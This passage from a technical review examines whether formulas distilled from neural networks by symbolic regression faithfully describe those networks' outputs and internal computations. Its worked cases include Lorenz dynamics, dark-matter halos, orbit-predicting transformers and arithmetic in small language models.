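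The formulas' mean squared error on the test half is almost double the network's, although both errors are small compared with the variation in the data. These errors put only loose limits on fidelity, which is how closely the formulas' predictions match the network's. The root-mean-square errors are 2.86 for the network and 3.96 for the formulas, so the root-mean-square distance between their predictions must lie between the difference of these numbers, 1.10, and their sum, 6.82. The mean squared difference between the predictions is therefore between 1.2 and 46.

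Readjusting the encoder and decoder closed 40% of the gap in test error without changing the formulas. That part of the gap arose because training had adapted the encoder to the network that the formulas replaced.

The network's learned coordinates explain only some of the differences between the formulas and the textbook equations. The Lorenz equations have no terms above second degree, and a linear change of coordinates cannot add any. Two of the three published formulas contain third-degree terms, such as −0.01x₁x₂². These terms may reproduce the network's errors, or the search may have used them in place of something simpler. Running the same search on the true rates of change, converted into the learned coordinates, would help to decide between these explanations. If the third-degree terms disappeared, the network would be their likely source.

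Tan and colleagues then tested the models on 200 new trajectories with random starting points. The formulas had a much lower average error than the network, both before and after the readjustment. They suggest that the network overfitted to a single trajectory and learned piecemeal rules that fail elsewhere.

However, the network did equally well on both halves of the original simulation, so it hadn't simply memorised the training points. Both halves follow the same attractor, the butterfly-shaped region where Lorenz trajectories settle. Random starting points can lie outside it, where the network had little or no training data. The network uses ReLU, so it tends to extrapolate in straight lines, while the true equations curve because they contain products of variables. The formulas also contain such products, which probably helped them.

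The choice of operators also contributed to the formulas' success on new trajectories. The search could use only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so it could build only polynomials, and the true equations are polynomials. The formulas' success is evidence that they capture something about the Lorenz system. It is not evidence that they describe the network, because they did better than the network on those trajectories by making different predictions.

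### The dark-matter formula

Cranmer and colleagues reported a similar reversal for their dark-matter formula when they retrained the network without the densest 20% of halos. These are the average absolute errors of the new network and of the formula distilled from it:

| | Halos used for training | Dense halos left out |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula's error is 28% higher than the network's on the training halos but 37% lower on the dense halos. The network's error more than doubles from the training halos to the dense ones, while the formula's rises by only 10%.

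The figures support the claim that the formula generalises better to dense halos, but not that it is more accurate overall. If we weight the two groups by their shares of the data, 80% and 20%, the average error is 0.079 for the network and 0.083 for the formula.

When Cranmer and colleagues fitted the formula to the full dataset, its error was 0.0882. This is hard to reconcile with the lower figure of 0.083, because constants fitted to all the halos should suit them at least as well as constants fitted to 80% of them. The two errors may come from different selections of halos or from separate runs of the fitting program, so small differences between them mean little.

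The formula's success on dense halos supports it as a claim about the world because neither its form nor its constants depended on those halos. Many functions fit the other 80% of halos about equally well but can give very different predictions for the dense ones, as the network did, so the formula could have failed this test. Cranmer and colleagues connect the result to the old observation that simple mathematics describes the physical world remarkably well.

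The same success shows that the formula doesn't describe the network exactly, since an exact copy would have made the network's errors too. We can even calculate a minimum for the difference between them:

1. For each halo, the network's error is at most the distance from the network to the formula plus the formula's error, so |f − y| ≤ |f − g| + |g − y|.
2. Averaging over the dense halos gives 0.142 ≤ D + 0.0892, where D is the average distance between the network and the formula.
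3. D is therefore at least 0.053, which is more than a third of the network's error.

On the training halos, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.018. The formula may describe the network fairly well there but differ from it on dense halos.

Part of the difference was deliberate, because Cranmer and colleagues refitted the formula's constants to the data after the search. Refitting makes sense for predicting halos, but a description of the network should keep the constants that match the network best.

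It is also unclear how much of the success is due to this particular formula. Other smooth, simple formulas might also have beaten the network on dense halos. A good test would be to fit the formula that scientists designed by hand to the same 80% of the data. If it also did better than the network, the advantage would come from simplicity in general.

### Training a network to be easier to distil

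If a network's function is too irregular for a short formula, one response is to train a smoother network. Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, argue that ordinary networks are accurate but "spiky", and that this is the main reason why formulas distilled from them predict poorly. They added one of two penalties during training:

- The Jacobian penalty limits how steeply the output changes near the training data. The program minimises the mean squared error plus λ times the average of the squared slopes, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and there is one slope for each input.
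- The Lipschitz penalty limits how steeply the output can change anywhere. It adds up the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch their input, and multiplies the total by λ.

Dhar and colleagues tested both penalties on 20 datasets, with 50 trials on each. They distilled the networks with gplearn, a simpler search program than PySR, and measured the formulas' R² on test data. On average, the Jacobian penalty raised R² by 0.053 and the Lipschitz penalty by 0.036. Averaging the separate results for each dataset gives slightly larger gains, 0.059 and 0.039.

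The formulas improved on every dataset, but by widely varying amounts. With the Jacobian penalty, the median gain in R² was only 0.028, and three datasets accounted for more than half of the total gain. R² rose from 0.11 to 0.33 on data about football players, but only from 0.9090 to 0.9105 on data from a power plant. Many of the formulas remained poor, and the average R² across the 20 datasets rose from 0.35 to 0.41.

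The penalties also made the networks themselves less accurate. For two datasets, Dhar and colleagues published the effect of different strengths. This table shows the Jacobian penalty with λ = 0.3, where "steepness" is the average size of the slopes:

| | California house prices: R² | Steepness | Concrete strength: R² | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.771 | 34.94 | 0.843 | 4.17 |
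| Network with the penalty | 0.559 | 0.39 | 0.621 | 0.43 |
| Formula fitted directly to the data | 0.427 | 0.63 | 0.097 | 1.86 |

R² fell by more than 0.2 on both datasets here, although Dhar and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small and controlled. In the main experiment, they chose λ separately for each trial, from values between 0.001 and 1, so many of the networks in that experiment may have lost less.

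A formula distilled from the penalised network describes only that network. This doesn't matter if the goal is a readable formula that predicts house prices, because the network is just a tool for finding one. But someone who has to explain the ordinary network, for example because a company already uses it, still has no explanation. The penalty removed some of the behaviour that needed explaining, including whatever made the ordinary network more accurate. The company could switch to the penalised network, but its predictions would be worse.

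Changing the training can help the search without reducing accuracy, as the penalty on large messages did for springs in the particle networks. A researcher can show how much the change affected the network by reporting how far the new network's outputs are from the old one's, along with the accuracy of both.

The experiment also leaves some doubt about whether irregular networks were the main cause of the poor formulas. Each search ran for only 10 generations with 1,000 formulas and used only the four arithmetic operators. A longer search with more operators might have found better formulas for the ordinary networks. Dhar and colleagues repeated the comparison with PySR and saw the same pattern, but only on the California data. R² on test data measures predictive accuracy, so a higher value doesn't by itself show that a formula follows its network more closely.

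The Jacobian penalty favours flat functions, which may or may not have short formulas. The line 100x is easy to write down, but its squared slope is 10,000 everywhere. The function 0.1 sin(5x) oscillates, yet its squared slope averages only about 0.125.

### Force laws from an orbit-predicting network

In the Lorenz and dark-matter cases, the formulas looked like plausible laws. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, obtained formulas that matched neither physics nor one another. They wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits accurately has also learned Newton's law of gravity, and proceeded as follows:

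1. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new orbits had an R² above 0.9999.
2. They trained it further to output the strength of the gravitational force, using 9,000 simulated systems. They also included two true force values from each of 1,000 test systems.
3. They recorded its force predictions at 1,000 randomly chosen points from the test systems.
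4. They used PySR to look for a formula that gives these predictions from the true masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r. The operators were addition, multiplication, reciprocal, sine, cosine and exponential, with a size limit of 20.
5. They repeated the search on five random samples, which they call galaxies.

Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r². These are the laws that the searches returned, apart from a constant factor:

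| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five don't contain the distance at all.

On their own, these results would show very little about the transformer. A search that was too short, used samples that were too small or had unsuitable operators could have returned strange formulas even for a network that followed Newton's law perfectly.

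Vafa and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they replaced the transformer with a simple program. The program receives the true state of each system, including the masses, and predicts the force from the two most similar states in the training data. Using the same points and search procedure, they recovered Newton's law on all five samples. The law needs only about ten nodes with these operators, well within the size limit. Because the search could find Newton's law in predictions that approximately follow it, search failure is a much less likely explanation for the transformer's results.

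The control doesn't show that the five strange formulas describe the transformer accurately. All five samples came from the same trained network, which computes one function. If that function has no short formula in m₁, m₂ and r, a search may return a different poor approximation for each sample. Vafa and colleagues instead conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Reporting each formula's error on its own sample and on the other four would help to distinguish these possibilities. A formula that fits its own sample well and the others badly has overfitted, and we can learn little about the network from one that fits all five badly.

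The control was also an easier target than the transformer because its program received the masses directly. The transformer received positions, and a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier star. The two force values from each test system gave the transformer some indirect information about the masses. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. The search then returned m₁/e^r, which at least falls with distance but isn't Newton's law.

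A more demanding control would take forces from Newton's law and add errors as large as the transformer's before running the search. If the search still recovered the law, the transformer's predictions must differ from Newton's law in a more systematic way. If the search failed, the transformer might roughly follow the law, with errors that keep the search from finding the law.

Later work supports the view that the network was at fault. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examines the transformer that Vafa and colleagues released. The transformer receives each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it has to learn which symbols stand for neighbouring positions. Liu and colleagues tried to recover the positions from the network's representation of these symbols and found only a moderate match (R² of about 0.86). Newton's law depends on distance, which a network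 can't calculate accurately without accurate positions.

Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs during training to make the predictions more stable. With a long history of positions as input, these networks fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. With only the most recent positions, they developed internal representations of Newtonian forces. The original transformer's failure therefore seems to depend on how it was designed and trained, and doesn't show that transformers in general can't learn the law.

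## Whether the formula reflects the network's internal computation

A formula can reproduce a network's outputs without following the steps the network uses to compute them. Fidelity measures only how closely the outputs match, so even perfect fidelity doesn't show that the steps are the same.

### The same output from different steps

Two programs can add up the whole numbers from 1 to n in different ways. The first keeps a running total and adds one number at a time. The second calculates n(n + 1)/2. Both return 5,050 for n = 100, and they agree for every other n, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them. But their intermediate values differ. For n = 100, the first program computes 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, while the second computes 101 and 10,100.

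Someone with access to the programs' internal values can tell them apart by changing a value during a run. Suppose we pause the first program after 50 numbers, when its running total is 1,275, and add 7 to that total. The final answer rises by 7, to 5,057. The second program never holds the value 1,275, so we can't make the same change.

Symbolic regression uses only inputs and outputs, so it would probably return n(n + 1)/2 for both programs. That formula matches the steps of the second program but not the first. The equivalent formula n²/2 + n/2 suggests a third sequence of steps. A preference for short formulas would favor n(n + 1)/2, but that preference is not based on how either program works.

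Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the steps inside neural networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, defines a mechanistic explanation as a description of a network's internal variables and the causal pathways between them. The description must predict behaviour on new examples and be testable by intervening on the network. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also requires direct manipulation of a network's internals to support causal claims. A formula fitted to a whole network's outputs may predict new outputs, but it doesn't identify anything inside the network to manipulate.

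### Arithmetic in a small language model

Tan and colleagues distilled the answers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on four tasks: adding two three-digit numbers, multiplying two three-digit numbers, counting the ones in a six-digit binary string, and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The prompts asked for only a number, but the responses also contained explanations, such as step-by-step working, so a small program extracted the final number from each. The distilled function includes both the model's written working and this extraction program, so an extraction mistake would count as an arithmetic error.

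The search used SymTorch's default operators and costs, but allowed only a single variable or constant inside a sine or an exponential. Tan and colleagues ran 5,000 iterations per search but don't report how many questions they asked or how closely the selected formulas fit the answers.

The correct formula was on the front for every task except counting, but PySR selected longer ones. Two of these are as follows, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and ε is a small constant:

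- **Addition:** x₀ + x₁ × (1.07 + 1/(x₀ − 70.16) − ε(x₁ + 1/(sin x₁ + 0.80)))
- **Multiplication:** x₁ × (x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

(The first plus sign in the addition formula is inferred, because multiplying the rest by x₀ would give results far too large for a sum.) Tan and colleagues conclude that the model gets these tasks mostly right but makes some systematic errors.

The formula x₀ + x₁ fits every correct answer exactly, so all its loss comes from wrong answers. Selecting by PySR's score alone would normally still pick it. For random three-digit numbers, the best constant has a mean squared error of about 135,000. If x₀ + x₁ had an error of 100, its score would be ln(135,000/100)/2 = 3.6, and a longer formula could beat that only by dividing the error by more than about 37 for each added node.

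PySR probably did not select x₀ + x₁ for one of two reasons. Its loss may have exceeded the default cut-off of 1.5 times the lowest loss, as a loss of 100 would if a longer formula had a loss of 60. Or a few very wrong answers may have dominated the loss, which would give x₀ + x₁ a low score. In both cases, the choice depends on how well formulas in the search can fit the wrong answers.

Those errors may be systematic, but the selected formulas are weak evidence that they are. In the multiplication formula, the reciprocal usually makes little difference. For 484 × 726, the formula gives about 351,219 instead of 351,384. But the reciprocal's denominator is almost zero when x₀ is 132, 223, 842 or 933. For 132 × 726, which is 95,832, the formula is wrong by more than 75,000, too much to be explained by rounding in the published constants. The search may have used these spikes to fit a few extreme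 answers, or the sample may have contained none of the four numbers. Testing the model on multiplications with these values of x₀ would show whether it makes the same errors.

A more general test would use new questions. Researchers could subtract the correct answers from the model's answers and check whether the formula's extra terms predict the differences. Tan and colleagues don't report such a test.

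The formula selected for the counting task contains only the first four of the six digits. Tan and colleagues suggest that the poor result may be related to theoretical limits on how well transformers can count. But those limits concern strings of arbitrary length, and there are only 64 strings of six binary digits, few enough for a network to memorise. One could test more simply whether the model uses the last two digits by changing them and seeing whether its answer changes.

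### How language models add

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99, using all 10,000 pairs. They found that the models represent a number partly by its position on a line and partly by its positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Numbers placed on circles can be added by rotation. On the circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180. The number at 180 degrees is 5, the last digit of 15. The other circles and the line supply the rest of the answer. Researchers call this the Clock algorithm.

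Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use this representation by a method called activation patching:

1. They ran a model on a sum and recorded its internal state at the first number.
2. They ran it again with a different first number.
3. During the second run, they replaced the state at the first number with the value of their fitted line-and-circles formula for the original number.
4. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the original answer.

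Inserting the state approximated by the line and circles raised the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the recorded state itself. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. The line and circles therefore preserve most of the information the model uses at that point.

They also fitted formulas to the inputs of 4,587 influential neurons in GPT-J, using straight lines and cosines with the same four periods. Replacing the neurons' actual inputs with the formulas' values preserved about 75% of the network's performance. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers, but they suspect it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

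By contrast, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, or heuristics, instead of following a single algorithm. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it supports every answer in that range. It helps with 226 − 68, but other neurons have to narrow the range to 158.

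Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of a model's arithmetic. They classified 91% of the most important neurons as heuristics. A neuron counted as a heuristic if the questions that most activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the questions a rule covered, so the match could be quite rough.

The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons in different terms. For example, a neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 could count as a heuristic in one account and as a reading from the period-10 circle in the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods a model uses together.

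Other studies describe addition in terms of digits and carries. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on five-digit addition learned each digit of the answer independently, and learned the last digit fastest because it needs no carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that a language model's internal states form groups according to the next digit of the answer, and smaller groups according to the carry.

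Rotation, heuristics and carrying all give x₀ + x₁ when they work without error. Finding that formula on the front is evidence that the model usually adds correctly, but it doesn't favour any of these methods over the others. The longer formula suggests where to look for errors.

The sine in the addition formula does not match the circles inside language models, because sin x₁ repeats about every 6.28 units, which is not one of the four periods. The search could not have returned a sine with period 10, sin(0.628x₁), because the settings allowed only a single node inside a sine. Neither Kantamneni and Tegmark nor Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the models they did study gave each answer as a single token (a unit of text), without written working.

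### Competing explanations of one network

Looking inside a network doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough to list the possible explanations. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, including

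- (A or B) and not (A and B), and
- (A and not B) or (B and not A).

They searched for explanations in two ways. The first started from circuits, which are parts of the network that connect inputs to an output. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, and counted an interpretation as valid if the operations' values always agreed with the neurons' activity. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

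In the second method, Méloux and colleagues started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold the algorithms' intermediate values. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

These totals exaggerate the number of different algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. XOR also has only four input combinations, apart from any added noise, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation. Still, the two competing algorithms can't both be the only correct account of the network's steps.

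As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. These figures exclude networks with no valid explanation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't list all its circuits, but they found 3,209 in its small final part alone. They acknowledge that the problem might disappear in large language models, but say someone would have to demonstrate this.

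One response, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is the pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps people predict or control the network. They cite a dispute over whether a method for finding algorithms in networks can misrepresent the network's mechanism by activating pathways that are normally dormant. Defenders replied in part that the method's explanations still allow prediction and control. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe motion differently but make identical predictions.

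The pragmatic view works well when people know in advance what they need to predict. For example, an engineer who replaces a slow network component with a formula only needs accurate outputs over the expected inputs. The view works less well for someone who wants to alter the network or use it in unfamiliar conditions, because two formulas that match on every test so far may make different predictions in those cases.

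Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues object that having one extra node is a poor reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation, and report that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. The same objection applies to choosing a distilled formula by node count. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out.

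### Testing a formula against the network's internals

Several tests can each rule out a particular claim that a formula matches a network's internal steps, but passing one doesn't prove that the steps are the same.

| Test | Claim it can rule out | Carried out on distilled formulas? |
|---|---|---|
| Distil components separately | A particular component computes the expected quantity | Yes, on particle networks |
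| Put the formula into the network | The formula preserves what the rest of the network needs | Yes, on the Lorenz model and a language model |
| Change intermediate values | The network uses a value from the formula at a particular place | Related tests only, on formulas that researchers chose themselves |
| Query outside the fitted range | The formula still describes the network there | Partly, mostly by comparison with true values |
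| Change operators and costs | A term appears regardless of the search settings | Only to a limited extent |
| Use a network with a known algorithm | The method recovers the steps of an algorithm | Only in a related control |

Fitting formulas to a network's components separately can reveal differences between networks that don't show in their final outputs. Tan and colleagues trained particle networks on four kinds of force. For charged particles, an ordinary network with 100-number messages had an average prediction error of 18.2, and a network whose messages were reduced to two numbers during training had an error of 19.4. The formula search recovered the form of the force law from both numbers in the reduced messages, but from neither of the two numbers it examined in the ordinary network. Across all four forces, eight out of eight searches succeeded on the reduced networks and four out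 of eight on the ordinary ones, though some of the recovered formulas had a small extra constant or included only one direction of the force.

Even a formula that fits a component well doesn't show how the component computes its output. Each of these edge models has three hidden layers of 300 units, and the formula describes only how the output depends on the input.

Replacing part of the network with the formula tests whether the other parts can work with the formula's outputs. Tan and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 28 feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. They compressed each layer's input to 32 numbers and its output to eight, then fitted one formula to each of the eight. For comparison, they tested the model with the layers skipped and with the original layers under the same compression. The table shows how much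 each change raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The unchanged model's perplexity was about 10.8.

| Layers changed | Skipped | Original with compression | Formulas with compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.565 | 0.451 | 0.444 |
| 4 | 3.815 | 2.955 | 2.547 |
| 7 | 9.262 | 10.059 | 6.375 |

When formulas replaced one layer, they avoided only about a fifth of the harm caused by skipping it. Without that comparison, the small increase of 0.444 could look like strong evidence that the formulas matched the layer. When formulas replaced seven layers, they did much better than the original layers did under the same compression. Good predictions therefore don't show that a formula is close to the layer it replaces.

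Tan and colleagues replaced layers with formulas, starting with those where the replacement did the least harm. In other layers, the formulas could fail badly. In the model's second layer, compression alone raised perplexity by 4.8, while compression with formulas raised it by 1,982. Retraining after the replacement can hide such failures, because the rest of the network adapts to the formula. A test of whether a formula reflects the network's internal computation should therefore measure the effect of the replacement before any retraining.

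Intervening on intermediate values tests the steps more directly. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. The digit at position D, counting from zero on the right, is

⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod means taking the remainder. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 15.9, which rounds down to 15, and the answer is 15.

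The networks gave the right answer for 99.83% of new combinations of N and B. Linear readouts recovered Bᴰ (R² = 1.00) and N / Bᴰ (R² = 0.96) from the internal state at the position of D. These results made it plausible that the networks followed the formula, but the readouts also worked fairly well on untrained networks.

Darade and Thorat then replaced the information that flowed from the position of D to the answer with information from another question. Using a question with a different N or B never changed the answer, although it should have if this route carried the quotient N / Bᴰ. When the other question had a different D, the answer changed to match it in 99.84% of cases. The route therefore carried information about D, not the quotient. A wider search suggested that the networks mostly kept N, B and D separate until the output, where they could still have calculated the quotient.

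Tan and colleagues report no comparable test of the intermediate values in a distilled formula. A researcher running such a test would first have to decide which values to look for. A network could compute m₂Δx / r³ by calculating r³ and then dividing by it, or by multiplying m₂ / r² by Δx / r. A negative result for one method wouldn't rule out the other.

Comparing a formula with the network outside the fitted range requires no access to the network's internals. The addition formula for Llama was fitted to three-digit numbers and has a spike at x₀ = 70.16, so it gives a result below −2,000 for 70 + 500. If Llama's answer is anywhere near 570, the formula doesn't extend to two-digit numbers. The Lorenz and dark-matter studies also went beyond the training data, but they measured errors against the true values, not the network's outputs. Even if a formula agreed with the network outside the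 fitted range, that wouldn't show that both follow the same steps.

Rerunning the search with different operators, or different penalties for using them, can show whether a term depends on those settings. For Llama, researchers could remove the reciprocal, or allow longer expressions inside a sine so that periods of 10 become possible. Dhar and colleagues made a limited check like this by repeating one comparison with a different search program. Even if a sine with period 10 appeared under many settings, it might only reflect errors that depend on the last decimal digit, and such errors could arise without any circles inside the model.

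The most informative check of the method would use networks whose algorithms researchers already know. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) includes purpose-built test networks and benchmarks among the ways to validate interpretability methods. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) cites InterpBench, a collection of partly synthetic transformers built for this purpose. A researcher could build one network that adds by carrying and another that adds by rotation, then distil both. If neither network made mistakes, their outputs would be identical, so distilling the whole networks could not tell them apart, but distilling their components might.

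The control in the orbit study by Vafa and colleagues comes close to such a test, because the search returned Newton's law when applied to a program that only looked up similar examples.
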